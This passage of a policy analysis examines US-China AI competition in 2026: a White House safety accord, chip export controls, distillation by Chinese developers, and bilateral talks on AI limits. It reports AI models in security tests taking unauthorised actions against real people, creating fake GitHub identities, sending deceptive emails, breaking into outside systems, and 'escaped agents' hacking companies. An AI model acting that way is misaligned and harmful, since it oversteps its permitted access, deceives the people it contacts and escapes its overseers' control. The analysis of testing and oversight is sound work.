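By September, three companies had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

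According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which closely follows the accord's wording, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. This includes ensuring that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". A separate internal team and an outside auditor both check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

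| | Order of 2 June | August framework | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Government, with the NSA choosing which models qualify | Officials from several agencies | The company and an auditor it works with |
| Main concern | Hacking ability | Hacking, biological weapons, nuclear networks | Dangerous abilities, alignment and unintended hacking |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release | During training and deployment |
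| Public text? | Yes, but the test is classified | No | Yes |

The accord covers more of what safety researchers worry about than the June order did, because it applies during training and mentions alignment. But the companies largely check themselves, and the reported wording sets no level of risk at which they must stop. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

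A joint promise could reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a company that hires auditors would no longer fall behind an American competitor that doesn't. But each company needs some assurance that the others are keeping the promise. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which is different from sharing their audit results with one another. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does little to ease the fear that China would use any delay to catch up.

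Rivalry plausibly explains why the accord is so light, since Trump had said earlier that month that he wanted to keep the American lead. His administration's general dislike of regulation explains it about equally well. Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed the order renaming AI the same day, but it was separate from the accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

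Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). As in the June order, he gave an intelligence official a leading role.

### Testing for what an enemy could do

Fear of rivals has clearly led to some testing that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Officials wanted to know whether a stolen or misused model could attack American networks. The armed forces have another reason to test, because an unreliable weapon endangers its own side. Memorandum 11 also requires military AI to be secure and controllable (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*).

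Tests designed to assess threats from an enemy mostly measure what a person could do with a model. Researchers who fear losing control of AI also want to know what a model might do by itself. A hacking test can reveal both. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained real software.

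The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the models would do this in normal use. The institute said that a few connected behaviours accounted for all 19 actions. But its researchers were looking for hacking ability and found models going after targets that nobody had given them, which is what the safety researchers worry about.

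The tests also caused some of the harm. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during evaluations. Meta's model broke into another company's service and made changes after an outside testing firm misconfigured the test environment. More testing does not necessarily make AI safer if companies test dangerous abilities in badly isolated systems. The British institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

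### Company policies that refer to competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. It allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

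If anyone can already download a rival's model that helps to make a biological weapon, a company prevents much less harm by refusing to answer the same questions. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards, and it doesn't depend on wanting to win the race. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is harder to use, or if a second dangerous model gives attackers something that the first one lacked.

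The promise to remain more careful than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how careful the rival is. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard that the others had to beat. That developer could be Chinese, and an open-weight model would be especially likely to trigger the clause because users can remove its safeguards. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expects competition to put pressure on its safety rules, though a case in which OpenAI lowered a safeguard and named the rival responsible would be stronger evidence of that pressure.

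The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it reserved the right to lower those safeguards if another developer reached the same danger point without equivalent protection. It said it would then press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, the same month as its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up the firm promise to stop. The revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little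 sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the race models, in which only a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. It also has the same weakness, because if three companies are nearly level, each can believe that it isn't clearly ahead, and none will delay.

Competition was a real reason for Anthropic's change, because the change follows directly from the reason the company gave. But Anthropic also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that there was little support in Washington for regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Much of the competition also came from other American companies, and an agreement with Beijing alone would not have removed that pressure.

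Anthropic acted cautiously at least once after weakening its written promise. Two months after revising the policy, it kept Mythos from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, adding another 150 on 2 June. It judged the danger of cyberattacks serious enough to accept that it might lose customers to close competitors by waiting.

On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Safety researchers expect this kind of behaviour from a race, but ordinary pressure to ship products could explain it just as well, and Basu's summary doesn't mention China. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought investors might also create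 pressure.

Some companies have asked the government to relieve some of this pressure. OpenAI argues in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic processes should settle the main choices about AI safety, and that Washington has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match. Federal rules would also bind OpenAI's American competitors. Senator Ted Cruz also wanted Congress to act, but said it must do so "without ceding ground to China", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. That condition is reasonable, but lawmakers could use it to reject almost any rule unless they estimate how much ground the rule would give up.

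### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, a dispute over codebreaking showed how the same rivalry can support opposite policies. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and military communications. They told the government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*.

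An agency that protects American secrets has an obvious reason to keep such weaknesses from China and Russia. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could also want to keep the weaknesses secret to use them itself. Both reasons come from rivalry, but only the first clearly makes the public safer.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers can find the same flaws, an American pause gives them time to do so and leaves the people who could repair the flaws knowing less.

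The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because fear of rivals is a good reason to restrict who sees a method of attack but not to stop looking for a defence. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

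How long that secrecy would help depends partly on how far behind the rivals are. If Chinese models could make the same discoveries about six months later, the United States would have about that long to prepare. Replacing encryption across banks, telephones and government networks usually takes years, so engineers would need to start before the secret was out.

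## Whether export controls and other measures keep the lead

A secret about weak encryption is useful only while rivals are behind, and the US government has several policies meant to keep them behind. It restricts sales of AI chips to China, tries to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and helps American companies build data centres and sell AI abroad. The evidence is strongest for chip controls, which have probably left Chinese developers short of compute. Even so, large numbers of restricted chips have reached those developers, some with the US government's permission.

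### Why Washington controls chips

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but compute requires chips, which someone has to make, ship and install. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the special memory they need is also scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A government with power over those companies can limit a rival's compute much more easily than its access to data and algorithms.

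In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first limits applied to chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed chips for China with similar processing power but slower connections. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that loophole by judging chips on processing power alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had little enough processing power to be sold in China but had fast memory that made it good at running trained models.

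In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

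The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. It quietly reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States.

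Under a January 2026 rule, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse a licence for such chips and began considering each application on its merits, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule required sellers to have the chips tested in the United States and to show that American customers had enough supply. It also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

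Chinese buyers also had to vet their own customers and keep blacklisted organisations from using the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This is probably the weakest condition, because it relies on a Chinese company to refuse its own country's armed forces on behalf of the US government.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in one quarter of 2026. It then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November. At 25 per cent, the government's share of that quarter's sales would be $600 million.

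### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy advanced chips can rent time on them in other countries and use the computing power from China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, put Nvidia servers in data centres across Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

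In May 2026 the export office confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that dropping the Biden rule had left this unclear. But renting the chips was still generally legal if neither their owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

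A new rule largely closed that route on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading its servers over several sites.

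The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made by foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden rule.

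The rule came out of a dispute inside the government. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the export office's own press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

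Congress may go further. The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of chips as well as their shipment. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Controls on shipment do little to stop this because no chip leaves the country. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but think politicians have not thought through the effects of such a law.

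### How many chips still reach China

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of its systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens, but estimates of its scale vary widely.

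Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The table shows the main figures from Grunewald and from Nanos and colleagues, along with Nvidia's own sales.

| Chips | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that entered mainland China under licence | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |
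| Licensed Hopper sales in one quarter of 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia |
| Megaspeed's imports, 2023 to November 2025 | 136,000 chips, $4.6 billion | Press reports |
| Shipments that a former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange | 240,000 chips, $7.5 billion | Two people who know the executive |
| Suspicious server trade in 2026 | At least $11 billion | Trade statistics |
| All restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Nanos and colleagues' private data |

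The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to count smuggled chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Chinese customers may still have used the chips that Nvidia did find, since they could legally rent them at the time.

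Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Prices are better evidence of trade in restricted servers, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones.

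The largest estimate is also the hardest to check, partly because outsiders must pay Nanos and colleagues for access to the underlying data. Grunewald says $2.5 billion of servers in another alleged smuggling case would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, the $7.5 billion of shipments in the table would need about 300 megawatts, a fifth of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come mostly from shipments nobody has described in public.

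Grunewald's estimate of licensed sales may be too low. A week after his article, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for one quarter, which would buy around 70,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid. The legal trade in that quarter was therefore on about the same scale as the suspicious trade, at roughly $3 billion a quarter. Refusing licences could have deprived China of nearly as much compute as catching every smuggler in those trade figures.

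### Whether the controls hold China back

Leaks on this scale do not show that the controls failed, because without them Chinese companies could have ordered as many chips as they could afford. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot, one of China's best AI developers, rents banned Nvidia servers that a drone distributor bought from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the company could not get its hardware in any normal way.

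In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a reporter says that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can find compute to spend it on. Working export controls would cause such a shortage, but AI chips are scarce everywhere, so part of it would exist without them. The best evidence that the controls add to the shortage is still the gap in compute between the US and China, and Huawei's trouble making competitive chips.

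If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of China's compute, the November rule could matter more than any earlier one. If China's compute doubles every year, losing half of it would set the country back one year. Its models would probably be set back less, because developers also improve their algorithms and learn from foreign models. Replacing the lost chips with Huawei's would reduce the delay further.

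Early signs suggest the rule has had an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

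The main argument against the controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) thinks Huawei and Cambricon will benefit most. Huang made a similar argument when he lobbied Trump for permission to sell more chips, saying that American companies should compete abroad to hold back their Chinese rivals.

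This argument depends on whether Chinese factories can make more chips. If Huawei already sells everything it can produce, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute rather than replacing a Huawei sale. Controls on chipmaking equipment help keep Chinese production low, and Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would tighten them. Castellano's point is stronger over a longer period, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will help pay for Huawei's research and write software for its chips.

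Washington may have created much of that incentive by changing its policy so often. It stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and licensed H200 sales ended less than a year after Trump allowed them. After these reversals, a Chinese company would want a domestic supplier even if it could buy American chips today. Beijing had wanted domestic suppliers since at least 2017, so the controls gave companies a reason to follow existing government policy.

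### How distillation gets round the chip controls

Chip controls do little to stop distillation because only text has to cross the border. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, collects its answers and filters out the bad ones. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word, until it tends to produce similar ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning steps, the student can also learn some of the teacher's methods.

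In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query. The demanding computation needed to produce a good answer runs on OpenAI's chips, and a Chinese team can then reuse that answer as often as it likes.

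Distillation still needs compute. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama, so the $600 covered only the last step. A Chinese developer also has to train or download a good base model before distilling another model's abilities into it, and needs chips to run the result. Chip controls and limits on distillation therefore support each other.

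American companies bar most Chinese users, so Chinese developers who want to distil American models have to do so covertly. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests while hiding their origin. Developers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one.

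### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation the same month. Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba another 28.8 million exchanges made between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded.

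Alibaba's alleged operation used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a company checking one account at a time might see nothing wrong. To detect such an operation, it has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They are also weak evidence of how much the student models learned. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, yet it is one of China's leading developers. It may have used other companies' models much more heavily, or needed less help.

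The three security agencies go further than Anthropic. They call distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so at most it could have helped train later versions of V3. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. Neither detail disproves the main accusation, but both suggest that the agencies were not very careful about what they counted.

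Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that distillation closed the gap. SCSP's figures, read approximately from an Epoch AI chart, show the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". If they began around then, most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns, and the gap widened during their first year. Undetected earlier distillation could explain some of the narrowing, however, and the gap might have widened further without distillation.

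A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people who know Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The second view fits the evidence better. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies distil models too.

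### Defences against distillation

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies about who was distilling their models and how, to help companies coordinate, and to work with them on better defences. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* summarises the plan. The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and list the organisations responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

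Sharing information is probably the most useful of these measures, because a single company can't easily notice a developer that spreads its requests over several companies. Sanctions might deter companies that sell abroad, but would have less effect on those that already expect the US government to restrict them.

The security agencies also advised companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. This could work well against a developer that collects millions of answers without checking each one. It could also give honest customers worse answers if the company suspected them by mistake, and they would not know why.

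Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside frontier companies and get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. Chinese developers could not distil a model without access to it, so the delay would also hold up their copies. But companies would lose sales while they waited, and if the Pentagon took a year to field a model, two months of exclusive access would end long before any soldier used it.

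### Building more AI at home

The United States can also extend its lead by moving faster itself. Private companies supply most of the money. According to an International Energy Agency report cited by ABC News, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to increase that by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. The government mainly helps by making it easier for companies to build. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. Builders still depend on local planners and on utilities that may need years to connect new data centres.

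The Genesis Mission is a more direct form of support. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so researchers could train AI models for science and use AI agents to run experiments. He compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's and gave the department 270 days to show a first version working on at least one problem.

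The Genesis Mission is unlikely to do much for the US lead in frontier models, because companies spend far more on them than the government does. It might do more for American science, and it could help the government regain some of the technical expertise it has lost to its suppliers. A fair test would be whether laboratories made discoveries sooner than they would have without it.

Lighter regulation has the least evidence behind it. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, on the theory that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Complying with state laws takes work, but it is hard to point to a frontier model that one has delayed. Federal restrictions, however, made two of Anthropic's models unavailable to every customer for 18 days in June 2026.

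A law Congress passed in December 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chips, authorises $150 million a year for two years to enforce the limits, and bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The investment limits might slow Chinese start-ups that need capital, but capital is no longer the main shortage at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

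### Selling AI to allies and to the rival

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The administration hopes that countries that build on American technology will not buy Huawei's, and will find it hard to switch later. The White House describes winning the AI race in similar terms.

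Export promotion and export controls can conflict. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are natural customers for American AI, but chips have also reached Chinese users through these countries. The November rule addresses this by letting qualifying American companies operate there without a licence if exporters report the shipments. This keeps American hardware in the region and makes it easier to supervise. A Malaysian company that wants to own its data centre faces much less favourable terms, and may consider Huawei's chips instead.

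The sharpest conflict is over chip sales to China itself. Kraus calls them a "notable exception" to a policy of separating the two countries' technology. Supporters can argue that selling China older chips is better than leaving the market to Huawei, and that the government gets a share of the proceeds. But that share gives the government a financial interest in a trade it describes as dangerous, and $600 million a quarter is a poor reason to supply more compute if American security depends on China's lack of it.

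Open-weight models create a similar problem. The White House's Action Plan encourages American companies to publish them so that other countries will build on American technology. Chinese developers can then train their own models on the outputs of these models without needing fraudulent accounts.

### What would show that a control had worked

The gap between American and Chinese models can't by itself show whether export controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The US government has also changed the rules so often that few lasted long enough to test.

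If the November rule works, the price of renting an Nvidia chip should rise in China compared with other countries, because Chinese customers will compete for fewer of them. The average price of servers that Malaysia and Indonesia send to China should fall as AI servers disappear from the trade. Chinese developers might limit how much customers can use their models, or release new ones later. If rental prices in China hardly move, smugglers or Huawei have probably filled the gap.

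Any effect on the models' ability should come later, since developers will keep releasing models trained on chips they already had. If Chinese models then went from about seven months behind American ones to a year behind, and American progress had not sped up for other reasons, the controls would explain much of the change.

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public could help test how much distillation matters. Chinese developers had far less opportunity to learn from it than from models that anyone could query. If they match it about as quickly as they matched earlier models, distillation matters less than US officials believe. A much longer delay would strengthen the officials' case, although Mythos may have been an unusually large advance that would have taken longer to match anyway.

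## Whether the rivals could agree on limits

The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but a shared limit on AI would require it. The usual objection to such a limit is that neither country can slow down because the other won't. American restraint would achieve little if China would race regardless, but if each country is racing only because the other is, both might prefer to stop together.

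### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve both countries' interests. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state's expected payoff is

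P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own AI would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Pausing makes AI completely safe, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

One of the cases that the paper plots is a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty about the technology. If the two states are equally capable, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The formula gives these payoffs for one state:

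| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. Below a C of about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do the same as its rival, so a joint pause can last if they trust each other. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races.

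When one state leads, the weaker one is more tempted to cheat. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. With C at 3, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the weaker state would race, because that would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent. Washington's efforts to extend its lead could therefore make an agreement less attractive to Beijing.

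The model's most important assumption is that a paused state can still win. In the model, "pausing" works like slow and perfectly safe development, so a state that pauses alone still gets superintelligence first 18 per cent of the time. In a real moratorium, a country that stopped would have no chance of winning while its rival carried on. If we change the model to reflect this, pausing alone is never the better choice, however bad a catastrophe would be, because it gives up any chance of winning without making the rival's AI safer. A joint pause could still hold, but only if each state trusted the other or could check what it was doing.

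Leaders also have to believe that a catastrophe would be very damaging. The paper argues that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order, and most of the other evidence shows what researchers and voters think, rather than leaders. The American Enterprise Institute, which opposes a ban, points out that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

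Given the model, it is hard to argue that racing is always rational. But the model can't show that Washington and Beijing could stop, because that depends on what their leaders believe and how well they can monitor each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

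Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced two measures in almost identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The only notable difference between the texts is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence".

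The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked outside companies in July. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

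The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

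Bessent described the agreement in two inconsistent ways. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a single drone's choice of target. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might still allow that drone to attack without human approval. He didn't explain what counts as involvement. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved, but may not be exercising much judgment.

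China's published account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it "under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

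The two countries had already put a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That promise had no inspections either, but it covered a single decision that each government has strong reasons of its own to keep in human hands. The Shenzhen understanding is potentially much broader, but either government could deny that it applies to a particular weapon.

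Neither side has offered to slow down. Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, posted an essay whose warnings resembled those of AI safety researchers. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, models might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. It also warned that algorithms could misjudge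 a situation in war and escalate a conflict very quickly.

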